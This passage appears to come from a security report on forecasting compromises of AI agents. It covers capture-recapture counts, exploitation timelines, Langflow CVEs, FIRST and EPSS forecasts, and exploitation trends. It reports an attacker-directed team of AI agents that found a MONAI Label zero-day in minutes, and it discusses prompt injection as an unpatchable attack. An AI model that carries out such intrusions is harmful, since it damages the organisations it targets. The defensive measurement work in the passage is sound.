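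Correcting for reporting delays could eliminate an apparent decline in agent incidents. In Arslan's catalogue, the monthly average fell by about a quarter between 2025 and early 2026, but there was no real decline if about a quarter of the early 2026 incidents had not yet reached the catalogue's sources.

Estimating F requires the date of the event and the date of the report, and agent records often lack one or both. It also requires delays to stay the same, but they change when curl closes for a month or NIST stops analysing most records. Even a perfect correction recovers only cases that somebody will eventually report, so dividing by F can't account for thefts that no one ever notices.

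### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count animals, tries to estimate the missing cases from the overlap between two lists. Suppose that one database holds 60 agent compromises and another holds 40, with 12 in both. If the databases collect independently, the second is a fair sample of all compromises. The first database has 12 of its 40 cases, or 30%, so it should have about 30% of all cases, and the total is

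N = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

The two databases contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different cases, so about 112 of the estimated 200 are in neither. The estimate is rough even if every assumption holds. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives a total of 191, with a 95% interval from about 120 to 265.

The independence assumption fails when both databases take their cases from the same news stories. This increases the overlap between them, which lowers the estimated total. Suppose there are 200 compromises and the press covers only 100. If the first database records 60 of those 100 and the second records 40, they would share 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 cases by chance, and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. This estimate matches the number of compromises in the news but misses the other 100, which neither database could have recorded.

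Lists of exploited vulnerabilities can be used to test for reporting bias, because CVE identifiers make their entries easy to match. 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage* compares CISA's catalogue with those of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, as they stood on 30 November 2026.

| Pair of catalogues | Entries in each | In both | Estimated total |
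|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and ENISA | 1,807 and 92 | 72 | 2,309 |
| CISA and CIRCL | 1,807 and 30 | 25 | 2,168 |
| ENISA and CIRCL | 92 and 30 | 10 | 276 |

The estimate of 276 is far too low, because CISA alone lists 1,807. The two European lists are short and evidently cover a similar part of the field, and all ten of the flaws they share are also in CISA's catalogue. The other two estimates agree, but this is weak support for them because ENISA's entries can carry a CISA tag, and CISA and ENISA added 56 of their 72 shared flaws on the same day as each other. The true number of exploited vulnerabilities is probably well above 2,300.

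Lists that cover different kinds of case cause the opposite error. The KEV catalogue and the AI Incident Database, for example, would overlap very little because their entry rules differ. If the lists of 60 and 40 shared only three cases, the formula would give 800. Failing to recognise that two entries describe the same attack has the same effect, and such matches are easy to miss because incidents have no common identifier.

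For agent compromises, a forecaster would do best with two lists that rely on different people to notice the compromise. One such pair would be breach notices from victims, which depend on the victim's logs and legal duties, and stolen agent tokens that researchers find for sale, which depend on what criminals choose to sell. Both lists would still miss a thief who uses a token without being detected and never sells it, so even an estimate based on both is better read as a minimum.

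## How does a vulnerability get from discovery to exploitation?

The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers determines how much warning a CVE record gives. A forecaster can use new records as an early signal if attackers mostly wait for disclosure, but the records arrive too late if attackers usually exploit flaws before then.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) examined incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US response team, from 1996 to 1999. It covered the three flaws with the most incidents and counted only reports with clear evidence of a successful intrusion. For all three, a patch was available at least a month before victims began reporting intrusions. Attacks rose sharply once someone had written a script that let unskilled people carry them out. Many security researchers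 in the late 1990s had instead assumed that attacks would rise after a flaw's discovery, peak when the vendor released a patch and then decline.

One of the three was in phf, a directory program shipped with two popular web servers. A researcher published the details on 5 February 1996, and advisories with a fix followed within weeks. The first known script to exploit the flaw appeared in June. Intrusions rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998. Even BIND, which handles much of the internet's address lookup, was still being successfully attacked for six months after disclosure. These were the most attacked flaws of their time, so they are a poor guide to how long attackers use an ordinary flaw.

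Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, fitted the same data with one formula:

C = I + S × √M,

where C is the cumulative number of reported incidents, M is the time in months since attacks began, and I and S are constants estimated for each flaw. If I is close to zero, half of the first year's incidents arrive in the first three months. The formula also fitted two later flaws. Early reports predicted how large a wave of attacks would be, but not how long it would last. The method could be useful for agent software, but it needs dated incident reports for each flaw, and the KEV catalogue has only one entry per flaw.

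*Modelling the Security Ecosystem* (Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues, 2009) used a much larger sample, about 27,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between 1996 and 2008. It compared each vulnerability's disclosure date with the dates when exploits and patches became available.

| Time | Exploit available | Patch available |
|---|---|---|
| Before the day of disclosure | 15% | 6% |
| By the end of that day | 78% | 43% |
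| Within 30 days | 94% | 72% |

These percentages exclude flaws for which Frei and colleagues found no date. The exploit column covers 9,243 flaws, the patch column covers 3,593 from seven vendors, and only 743 are in both. An exploit here means published code, including researchers' proofs of concept, so the table doesn't show when attacks began. For example, a flaw published with a demonstration counts as having an exploit on the day of disclosure, even if no attacker was involved.

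Public exploit code is also much rarer than a reader might infer from the table. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues found it for about 4.1% of CVE identifiers. Frei and colleagues, who covered a different period and searched more archives, found it for roughly a third of the flaws they studied. A forecaster who applied the 94% to every CVE record would expect about 23 times as many exploits as one who used the 4.1%.

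In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's antivirus software to find out when attacks begin. For each known vulnerability, they identified malicious files that exploited it and looked up when those files first appeared on any of the machines. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure between 2008 and 2011, and 11 of these were not previously known as zero-days. The attacks had lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months.

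For 15 of the 18 flaws, these attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. So for many flaws, most victims are attacked after disclosure, even when the first were attacked long before it.

The 18 zero-days are an undercount, because the method missed about eight known zero-days a year, as well as attacks that didn't use an executable file. Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-days for the same four years. If the seven previously known cases among the 18 were all on that list, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of 43 × 18 / 7, or about 110. This assumes that the analysts were equally likely to notice every kind of zero-day.

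The 312-day average also covers only flaws that attackers were eventually caught using. The private stockpile of exploits that Ablon and Bogart studied had an average life of 6.9 years from a flaw's first discovery to its public disclosure. Attackers who use a flaw sparingly can probably keep it for much longer than the Symantec average.

Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, modelled the order of six events rather than the time between them: the vendor learns of the flaw, a fix is ready, users have installed it, the public learns of the flaw, exploit code becomes public, and attacks occur. Six events can happen in 720 orders, but the rules in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* reduce these to 70. A fix cannot exist before the vendor knows of the flaw, and nobody can install it before it exists. The model also assumes that the vendor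 finds out no later than immediately after the public does, and that public exploit code immediately makes the flaw public.

The model gives a baseline for judging vendors. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* calculates that if the next event at each step were picked at random from those possible, a fix would be ready before attacks 37.5% of the time, and users would have installed it before attacks 19% of the time. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* reports that Microsoft had a fix ready before any observed attack for 2,655 of 2,694 vulnerabilities, or 99%. That is far above chance, but most of those flaws must never have been attacked, and each unattacked flaw counts as a success. The 39 failures are more useful to a forecaster, especially as a share of the flaws that attackers used.

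### Do flaws run out?

Forecasting disclosures requires an assumption about how people find flaws. If a product contains a fixed number of flaws, each one found and fixed leaves fewer to find, so discoveries should eventually slow down.

Alhazmi and Malaiya's model, which *Time Lag-Based Modelling for Software Vulnerability Exploitation Process* reviews along with its predecessors, is the best-known version of this idea. It assumes that the rate of discovery depends on both the number of flaws already found, y, and the number left:

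dy/dt = A × y × (B − y).

B is the total number of flaws that people will ever find, and A sets the speed. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

y(t) = B / (B × C × e^(−ABt) + 1),

where C depends on how many flaws were known at the start. Discovery is slow while a product has few users, speeds up as it becomes popular, and slows again when few flaws are left and users move to something newer. It is fastest when y is half of B.

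When a product is young and y is small compared with B, the equation is approximately dy/dt = AB × y, so we can estimate AB from the data but not B itself. The table compares two hypothetical frameworks that each start with 10 known flaws and have the same AB of 1.2 per year.

| Years since the start | Known flaws if B = 200 | Known flaws if B = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 33 |
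| 2 | 73 | 105 |
| 4 | 173 | 758 |

The two counts differ by three flaws after one year, which is well within ordinary noise, but after four years one is more than four times the other. Fitting the curve to a framework's first year could therefore give almost any long-run total.

Eric Rescorla doubted that finding flaws reduces the number left enough to matter. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, he chose, wherever he could, assumptions that favoured a benefit from finding flaws, but still could not rule out that people find them in a given program at a constant rate for years. Linear and exponential trends fitted his data for Red Hat Linux 7.0 but not for Windows NT 4, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD.

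Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter then ran a more careful test in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, through 15 releases over seven and a half years. They traced each of 140 reported vulnerabilities to the release that introduced it, which let them separate old flaws from those that came with new code. Of the 140, 62% were present at the start of the study. The estimated reporting rate for these old flaws fell from about 19 a year to about nine. Their model suggested that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws by the end of the study.

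Depletion in OpenBSD was therefore real but slow, with the rate of discovery halving about every seven years, or falling roughly 10% a year. Conditions there also favoured depletion, because 61% of the code did not change during the study. Agent frameworks add features constantly, and each release can bring new flaws. In a one-year forecast, depletion at OpenBSD's speed would be too small to notice beside the growth in users and researchers.

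AI tools might use up the supply of undiscovered flaws sooner by finding old ones faster, but curl kept receiving reports even after hundreds of fixes. Some theorists think the supply is effectively unlimited. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theory of computation to argue against the view that only a manageable number remain, and *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) offers a formal proof that code can have infinitely many. Even if both are right, a forecaster needs to know how many flaws people can find at a reasonable cost, and that number can fall.

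A new product can also look safer than it is. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied the time from a version's release to its first four disclosed vulnerabilities. It found that the wait for the first, which it called the honeymoon, depends mainly on how well people know the system and much less on the quality of the code. A forecaster should expect an agent framework with no CVE records to acquire some once it becomes popular, and to have a short honeymoon if it reuses components that attackers already know.

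### How fast attackers move now

"Time to exploitation" depends on the starting event, which can be the publication of a CVE record, the release of a patch or the first public mention of the flaw. The measurement usually ends at the first attack that anyone noticed, which can be much later than the first attack.

In 2014, the data company Recorded Future found that attacks on 188 exploited vulnerabilities typically came 7.5 days after publication (Lemos, 2014, *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds*). Bilge and Dumitras had found that 42% of the vulnerabilities in their field data were under attack within 30 days of disclosure. The figures are hard to compare because the samples differ, and neither sample includes flaws that nobody attacked.

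Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures the time from a patch's release to exploitation. Its average fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 32 days in 2021–2022 and five days in 2023, and has since become negative, meaning that exploitation comes before the patch on average. VulnCheck measures from the publication of the CVE record. Of the vulnerabilities it added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, attackers had used about 29% on or before the day the record was published, up from about 24% a year earlier.

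The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative because attacks that precede the patch count as negative numbers. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and one flaw 312 days before it. The average is (9 × 10 − 312) / 10, or about −22 days, although nine of the ten owners had 10 days to patch. Because a single old zero-day can make the average negative, the median would better summarize how long a typical owner has.

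In Google's recent data, however, the median time to exploitation is probably negative too. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 127 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in 2025. If the 90 zero-days are all among those 127, attackers used 71% of them before a patch existed.

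These figures use Google's definition of a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Bilge and Dumitras used a stricter definition, which required an attack before disclosure. In 2026, someone published code for several Windows flaws before Microsoft had a fix, and attackers adopted two of the tools, RedSun and UnDefend, within about a week (Expert Insights' *Six Windows Zero-Days Dropped Without Warning Show the Cracks in Coordinated Disclosure*). If the attacks began before a patch was out, the flaws those tools exploited were zero-days by Google's definition but not by Bilge and Dumitras's.

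Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, already more than in all of 2025 and on pace for about 210 over the full year. Greig reports that Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly building exploits for flaws that vendors had already patched, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and read patches and advisories. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which sells remote-access tools. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week.

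Part of the apparent speed-up in exploitation arises because recent data are missing the slower cases. A flaw disclosed in November 2026 enters that year's statistics only if attackers exploit it within weeks. If they first exploit it in 2028, the 2026 average will rise, but by then people will have quoted the lower figure. The newest year therefore always looks faster than it eventually turns out to be, so forecasters should compare years only over the same follow-up period, such as the first 60 days after disclosure.

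### Langflow and MONAI Label

Langflow, the visual tool for building agents, is an example of agent software that people run on their own servers. Its first flaw listed in the KEV catalogue, CVE-2025-3248, let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. The next one listed, CVE-2026-33017, had much the same effect. The attack on MONAI Label, the medical imaging tool, is not counted as an agent compromise, but its dates show how the record of a zero-day differs.

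| Event | CVE-2025-3248 (Langflow) | CVE-2026-33017 (Langflow) | MONAI Label zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | 7 April 2025, a week after the fix | 17 March 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| First known attack | By 5 May 2025 | 18 March 2026 | Between 8 and 10 September 2026 |
| KEV listing | 5 May 2025 | 25 March 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
| Disclosure to KEV listing | 28 days | 8 days | 3 days |

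For CVE-2025-3248, owners who installed the fix promptly had some time to spare. For CVE-2026-33017, the security company Sysdig saw the first attacks about 20 hours after the advisory came out. Many companies could not have tested and installed an update in that time, even if they had read the advisory at once. The KEV listing came a week after those attacks, so a forecaster who used listing dates as attack dates would have estimated eight days to exploitation instead of one.

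Five Langflow flaws are now in the catalogue. The second was listed nearly eleven months after the first, and the later gaps were about eight, seven and four weeks. Five listings are too few to establish a reliable trend, but there is no sign that the supply of flaws is running out. The S-shaped curve would predict this for a product that is still gaining users.

*Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attacker, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, who told a team of AI agents to take control of servers at universities in East Asia. The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours, and most of it failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database without success, and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server. On the third target, they found a previously unknown flaw in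 MONAI Label and were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they started mapping the application.

The attack entered the public record more than ten weeks after it happened, and there was no gap between discovery and exploitation for a model to measure. Anyone counting exploited vulnerabilities in October would have missed this vulnerability. Amazon knew of it only because the attacker had left the server that controlled the agents open to the internet, with a full history of their work. More careful attackers may have done the same thing elsewhere without anyone finding out.

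These cases suggest two different forecasts for agent software. A forecaster can use recent disclosures in popular, internet-facing products to estimate the number of attacks on flaws with a public advisory, with a lead time that may now be as short as a day. For attacks on unknown flaws, there are no disclosures to use, so the forecaster has to rely on their past frequency, and counts for the most recent months are incomplete.

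### Compromises without a patch or a flaw

All the lifecycle models assume that there is a flaw and that someone eventually fixes it. Many attacks on agents don't fit this assumption.

Prompt injection has no final patch. In CERT/CC's model, every vulnerability's history includes a fix and its installation. Removing these two events reduces the 70 possible orders of events to 12. It also eliminates six of the 12 outcomes that CERT/CC considers desirable, because those six require a fix to arrive before another event. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh say a flaw can "die" when owners patch the affected systems, when owners retire them, or when attackers lose interest, but only the last two are possible for prompt injection.

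Vendors can still make the attack less likely to work. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the success rate depended mainly on the model, so switching models may greatly reduce the risk without eliminating it. A forecaster would do better to treat prompt injection as having a success rate per attempt than as a flaw that is either fixed or not, since that rate can change with every model release. Time to exploitation means little here because the general technique has been public for years, so there is no sensible date to count from. One can still date a particular demonstration and the first attack that copies it.

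The vendor of a hosted agent can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Nearly all the intrusions that Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh studied affected owners who had not installed an available patch. Hosting largely removes this delay between a patch's release and its installation. Google attributes the growth in 2026 to quick attacks on patched flaws, which should therefore affect self-hosted software such as Langflow far more than hosted agents. Applying Langflow's record to all agents would overstate the number of attacks that follow disclosure.

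A vendor that repairs its own servers may never say when it learned of a flaw, when it fixed it or whether anyone had exploited it. For forecasting compromises of hosted agents, incident reports such as those on Meta's account-recovery chatbot are therefore likely to be a better starting point than the timing of disclosures.

Malicious add-ons need no vulnerability. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh noted that when someone creates a flaw on purpose, it is discovered at the moment it is created. With a malicious package, exploitation can begin then too, as soon as the first person installs it. The damage depends on how long the package stays available and how many people install it in that time. For the tampered Codex add-on, a month at its reported weekly rate comes to about 125,000 downloads. The number of victims must be lower, because the same developer or an automated system may download a package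 many times.

The compromise continues after the package is removed from the registry, because each stolen token works until it expires or its owner revokes it. An owner who has only updated the software may not know there is a token to revoke. The length of this last stage depends on how quickly victims find out and how long vendors keep tokens valid, and CVE records include neither.

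## How accurate are forecasts of vulnerabilities and of exploitation?

Forecasting attacks on disclosed flaws requires estimating how many flaws will be disclosed and what share of them attackers will exploit. FIRST, the association of incident response teams, forecasts the yearly number of CVE records. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit each flaw. In 2026 the number of records grew far beyond FIRST's median forecast, and security companies disagree about how much exploitation grew with it.

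### FIRST's forecast for 2026

Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026 FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVE records for the year, with a 90% prediction interval from 30,012 to 117,673. FIRST (2026) describes the method as a statistical model of past CVE counts from NVD and MITRE. The model allows for a change in publication patterns in 2017–2018, and FIRST tuned it to predict the range of outcomes accurately as well as the central figure.

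The wide range was partly a response to 2025. FIRST's range for that year ended at 50,000, and it counted 49,972 records. A result that near the edge of the range is closer to a miss, although Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) calls the prediction "bang on". Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, told the magazine that the new method allows asymmetric intervals because the count is more likely to rise than to fall. Infosecurity Magazine credits the new method with a 7.48% error for 2025, but if FIRST adopted it only after that year, the low error came from the older method.

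The bounds are lopsided as counts but evenly spaced as ratios. The median is 1.98 times the lower bound, and the upper bound is 1.98 times the median. This fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve, so the forecast can be written as

P(N > x) = 1 − Φ(ln(x / 59,427) / 0.415),

where N is the year's total and Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability. By this formula, FIRST gave about a 30% chance that 2026 would bring fewer records than 2025, although the total had risen every year since 2020. It gave a 5% chance to a total above 117,673. Leverett put that chance at 10%, which would be right only if the whole 10% outside the interval lay above it.

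By 5 December, Epoch AI's table showed 109,348 records for 2026, 8,325 short of the upper bound. At November's pace of 574 a day, the total would pass that bound around 19 December and end the year near 124,000, making the median 52% too low. Under FIRST's distribution, a total that high had about a 4% chance.

A 90% interval should miss one year in ten, but two years in a row at or beyond the top of the range suggest that FIRST underestimates growth. The median was also no better than assuming that records would grow by 20% again, as they did in 2025, which would have given about 57,500 for 2026.

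The wide interval was the more useful part of the forecast. The interval score, a standard measure in which lower is better, charges a forecaster for the width of the interval and for any miss. If the outcome x falls above the upper bound U, the score is

S = (U − L) + (2/α) × (x − U),

where L is the lower bound and α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. With a total of 124,000, FIRST's interval scores about 214,000. A forecaster who had trusted the June revision of about 66,000 to within 10% either way would score about 1,040,000, nearly five times worse.

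| Forecast for 2026 | Total | Shortfall against 124,000 | When the count passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, monthly forecasts that Gamblin used | 43,757 | 65% | Late July |
| February, FIRST's median | 59,427 | 52% | Early September |
| June, FIRST's revision | About 66,000 | 47% | Mid-September |
| September, experts cited by Greig | 96,000 | 23% | Mid-November |
| February, FIRST's upper bound | 117,673 | 5% | About 19 December, at November's pace |

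FIRST's forecasts for later years already look too low. Its February medians were 51,018 vulnerabilities for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, both lower than its median for 2026, and its upper bound for 2028 was about 193,000. Twelve months at November's pace would produce about 207,000.

### Two February forecasts and five totals for 2025

Gamblin measured the 46% overshoot in the first four months against a forecast of 43,757 for the year and does not mention the forecast of 59,427. The comparison is month by month, and the twelve monthly forecasts that Gamblin lists add up to 43,757. The two February figures evidently come from different models. Gamblin writes that the February model was trained on data from 2024 and 2025, whereas the model behind the headline median of 59,427 uses data going back to before 2017.

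The overshoot looks much larger against the lower figure because that figure was a forecast of decline, to about 9% below the 2025 total. CNAs published 15,941 records in the first four months of 2025 and 20,293 in the same months of 2026, for which the monthly forecasts added up to 13,873. Of the 6,420 records above forecast, about 2,070 make up for the decline that was forecast but did not happen, and the other 4,350 are growth over 2025. Spreading the median forecast of 59,427 over the year in the same proportions as the monthly forecasts gives about 18,800 records by the end of April, and the actual count was only 8% above that.

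FIRST's June revision combined the two baselines. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), which summarises the revision, gives the 46% overshoot and the new total of about 66,000. Salivio's *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (2026) compares the new total with the earlier median of 59,427. A reader could easily conclude that FIRST had raised its median by 46%, but the increase was 11%.

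Even the number of CVEs published in 2025 is uncertain. FIRST's 49,972 is the highest published figure. *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers* (Quinn, 2026) reports "more than 49,100", and Trend Micro (2026) cites a count by Gamblin of 48,185. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 48,150 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, and Epoch AI's monthly table adds up to 47,801.

The highest and lowest published vulnerability totals for 2025 are 4.5% apart, more than half the size of the 7.48% error that FIRST reported for that year. One cause is that records change after publication. Epoch AI (2026) explains that people amend them, and its own figures for 2025 have risen since it first published them. A total taken on New Year's Eve also probably includes some records that CNAs later withdrew. Another cause is that counters use different databases, and NVD and the CVE Program can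 date the same record differently. Forecasters should therefore name the data source and the date on which they will check the total before they make the forecast.

### Why the forecasts were too low

GitHub and VulnCheck together published 4,339 more records in the first four months than in the same months of 2025, almost exactly the growth in the total. GitHub went from 785 to 4,313 because it had expanded its team and was giving identifiers to old advisories that had only GitHub's own numbers. VulnCheck, which assigns identifiers to flaws that no other CNA has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Increases and decreases at other organisations roughly cancelled out. For example, Patchstack, which covers WordPress plugins, published 43% fewer records.

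Gamblin expected GitHub's growth to level off when it ran out of old advisories, which was reasonable given the data through April. But the total tripled between April and November, and the new records came from a much wider group of companies.

Microsoft averaged about 100 advisories a month before June, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post for Cisco's threat research unit, Talos. Microsoft's releases had 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026). Microsoft attributed its July surge to AI discovering vulnerabilities, and Dontje attributes the wider rise to AI models working through decades of old code.

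The CVE records give only weak support for AI as the cause. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing", according to Cornelißen. But VulnCheck could credit only 442 CVE records to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found 1,061 records from the first half that were attributed to AI-assisted discovery, or about 3%. Researchers don't have to state which tools they used, so the true share must be higher. The main evidence for AI is still the timing and the jump in so many vendors' counts at once. Epoch AI adds that more people may simply have become interested in looking for bugs.

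### What exponential smoothing can anticipate

Gamblin's revised total of 65,632 came from exponential smoothing, a method that averages past counts and gives more weight to recent ones. In its simplest form, the model keeps a running level,

level(t) = α × y(t) + (1 − α) × level(t − 1),

where y(t) is the count on day t and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the model forgets. Here α has nothing to do with the α in the interval score. The forecast for every later day is the latest level. Fuller versions add a trend and a repeating weekly pattern.

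The method handles regular patterns well. CNAs publish 42.8% of records on Tuesdays and Wednesdays and only 8.1% at weekends, and a weekly term can capture this. The method also adjusts to changes that have already happened. If the count jumps from 180 a day to 570 and α is 0.1, the level reaches about 434 after ten days and 553 after thirty. That is why the May revision accounted for GitHub's expansion, which the February forecast had missed.

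But the method can't anticipate a change whose cause hasn't yet affected the counts. Gamblin's data ended on 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. CNAs published fewer records in April than in March, so the data showed no sign of the coming surge for the model to extrapolate.

| Month in 2026 | Gamblin's revised forecast | Published, by Epoch AI's count | Published ÷ forecast |
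|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 1.3 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 1.7 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 2.6 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 3.1 |

FIRST announced its revised forecast of 66,000 vulnerabilities in mid-June, when the May count was already 28% above the forecast for that month. Rerunning the model with the May data would have shown part of the problem.

Gamblin wrote that the model assumes current publication habits will persist, and warned that the total could turn out "materially lower" if GitHub and VulnCheck slowed down. That was the wrong direction. Gamblin had anticipated the cause, predicting in the same review that AI-assisted auditing would become structurally significant in the second half of the year, but the model had no way to use that judgement. A forecaster could have run a second scenario in which large vendors scan all their old code, and given it some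 weight.

The same weakness could now cause an error in the other direction. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. It bases this on format string flaws, a type of programming mistake that emerged as a new class in 2000. Discoveries of these flaws rose until 2005 and then declined (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Monthly growth in all CVE records has slowed, from 26% in August to 22% in September, 14% in October and 1% in November. One flat month is weak evidence of a peak, but a model fitted to all of 2026 would project a steep rise.

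### How EPSS predicts exploitation

Every day, EPSS recalculates the probability that each flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. It uses public facts about the flaw, such as its vendor, its age, the type of mistake, the parts of its CVSS score, the wording of its description, and whether anyone has published exploit code or added it to a hacking tool. The model is trained on exploitation attempts that security companies detect with network sensors and honeypots, and it learns which combinations of facts tend to come before them.

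EPSS's developers have changed what it predicts. Version 1, public since 2021, used a simple regression to estimate the chance of exploitation within a year of disclosure. Version 2, in 2022, moved to a 30-day window and a large collection of decision trees. Version 3 followed in 2023 and version 4 in 2025. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced version 5 for 15 June 2026, with better detection of published exploit code and a model that scores more than 318,000 CVEs.

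Precision and coverage measure how well such a ranking works. Precision is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the ranking flags. If attackers exploit 25 of 1,000 flaws and a team patches the 40 with the highest scores, including 20 of the 25, the ranking has a precision of 50% and a coverage of 80%. Patching more flaws raises coverage and usually lowers precision.

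Empirical Security combines precision and coverage in one score, which is 1 for a perfect model and about 0.025 for random guessing. On data from 4 May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, an improvement of 23%. The score appears to be the area under the precision-coverage curve, which for random guessing equals the share of flaws that attackers exploit. If so, sensors detected attempts against about 2.5% of all CVEs, or roughly 8,000.

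This also explains why CVSS is a poor guide. Empirical Security points out that patching everything scored 7.0 or higher would cover more than half of all CVEs. Even if that half included all 8,000 exploited CVEs, they would make up at most about 5% of the flaws patched.

A score must also be calibrated if a forecaster wants to count with it. In a calibrated system, attackers exploit about 10% of the flaws that score 10%. The scores then add up to an expected number of exploited flaws,

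E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

so the EPSS scores of all known flaws in agent frameworks would give an expected number for the next 30 days. Cutting the list at a threshold loses this property. Gamblin counted a flaw as "actionable" if it was in the KEV catalogue or scored above 10%. By that rule only 69 of the 10,800 records forecast from GitHub and VulnCheck for May to December would need urgent attention. But if the other 10,731 had an average score of 0.5%, attackers would be expected to exploit about 54 of them in a 30-day period.

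EPSS has several limits for forecasting agent compromises. It scores only published CVEs, so it gives no probability for a stolen token, a tampered add-on or the takeover of Meta's account-recovery chatbot. The sensors it relies on mostly detect attacks on servers that anyone can reach, and may never detect a targeted attack on one company's internal agent. A new flaw has little history, so its first score depends mainly on the product and the description.

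EPSS can't forecast a full year of exploitation, because most of the flaws that attackers will use in 2027 have no CVE record yet. The comparison of EPSS versions 4 and 5 predates the surge of AI-found flaws. If attackers now use AI to build exploits from patches, flaws without published exploit code may be more likely to be exploited than they were in the training data.

### Did exploitation rise with disclosure?

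*The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) compared the first nine months of 2026 with the same period of 2025. CVE records rose by 105%. KEV additions rose by 37%, after a 30% rise the year before. Rosendahl concluded that the number of flaws found is a poor measure of the number attackers use.

Other lists give different results, partly because they count different things. About a third of CISA's 2026 additions to the KEV catalogue are flaws from 2025 or earlier. Cisco Talos describes the catalogue as conservative and limited by what US federal agencies can see. VulnCheck counts a flaw of any age in the period when someone first reports its exploitation. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw on its list. Google counts the exploited flaws that its own researchers track.

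Lists of exploited flaws overlap only partly. VulnCheck's list for the first half of the year has 495 flaws. Its canaries, which are real vulnerable machines set up as bait, recorded attacks on 61 of them, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 exploited flaws for the same six months.

To compare the lists, suppose that the number of exploited flaws E depends on the number of CVE records N as

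E = c × N^b,

where c is a constant. If b is 0, volume has no relation to exploitation. If b is 1, exploitation rises in proportion. Each pair of growth rates gives an estimate of b, which is the logarithm of the growth in E divided by the logarithm of the growth in N.

| List | Comparison | CVE records | Exploited flaws | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 against first half of 2025 | +48% | About +10% | 0.25 |
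| CISA's KEV catalogue | January–September, 2026 against 2025 | +105% | +37% | 0.44 |
| Google | Monthly average, January–August 2026 against all of 2025 | +79% | +67% | 0.88 |

The growth in CVE records for VulnCheck and Google comes from Epoch AI's table. VulnCheck's 10% is calculated from the share of exploited flaws, which fell from 1.9% to 1.4% in a year, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Each b rests on only two points in time, and a common cause, such as AI tools used by both researchers and attackers, could produce the same pattern. The choice of list still makes a large difference. If CVE records doubled again, the three values of b would imply increases in exploited flaws of 19%, 36% and 84%.

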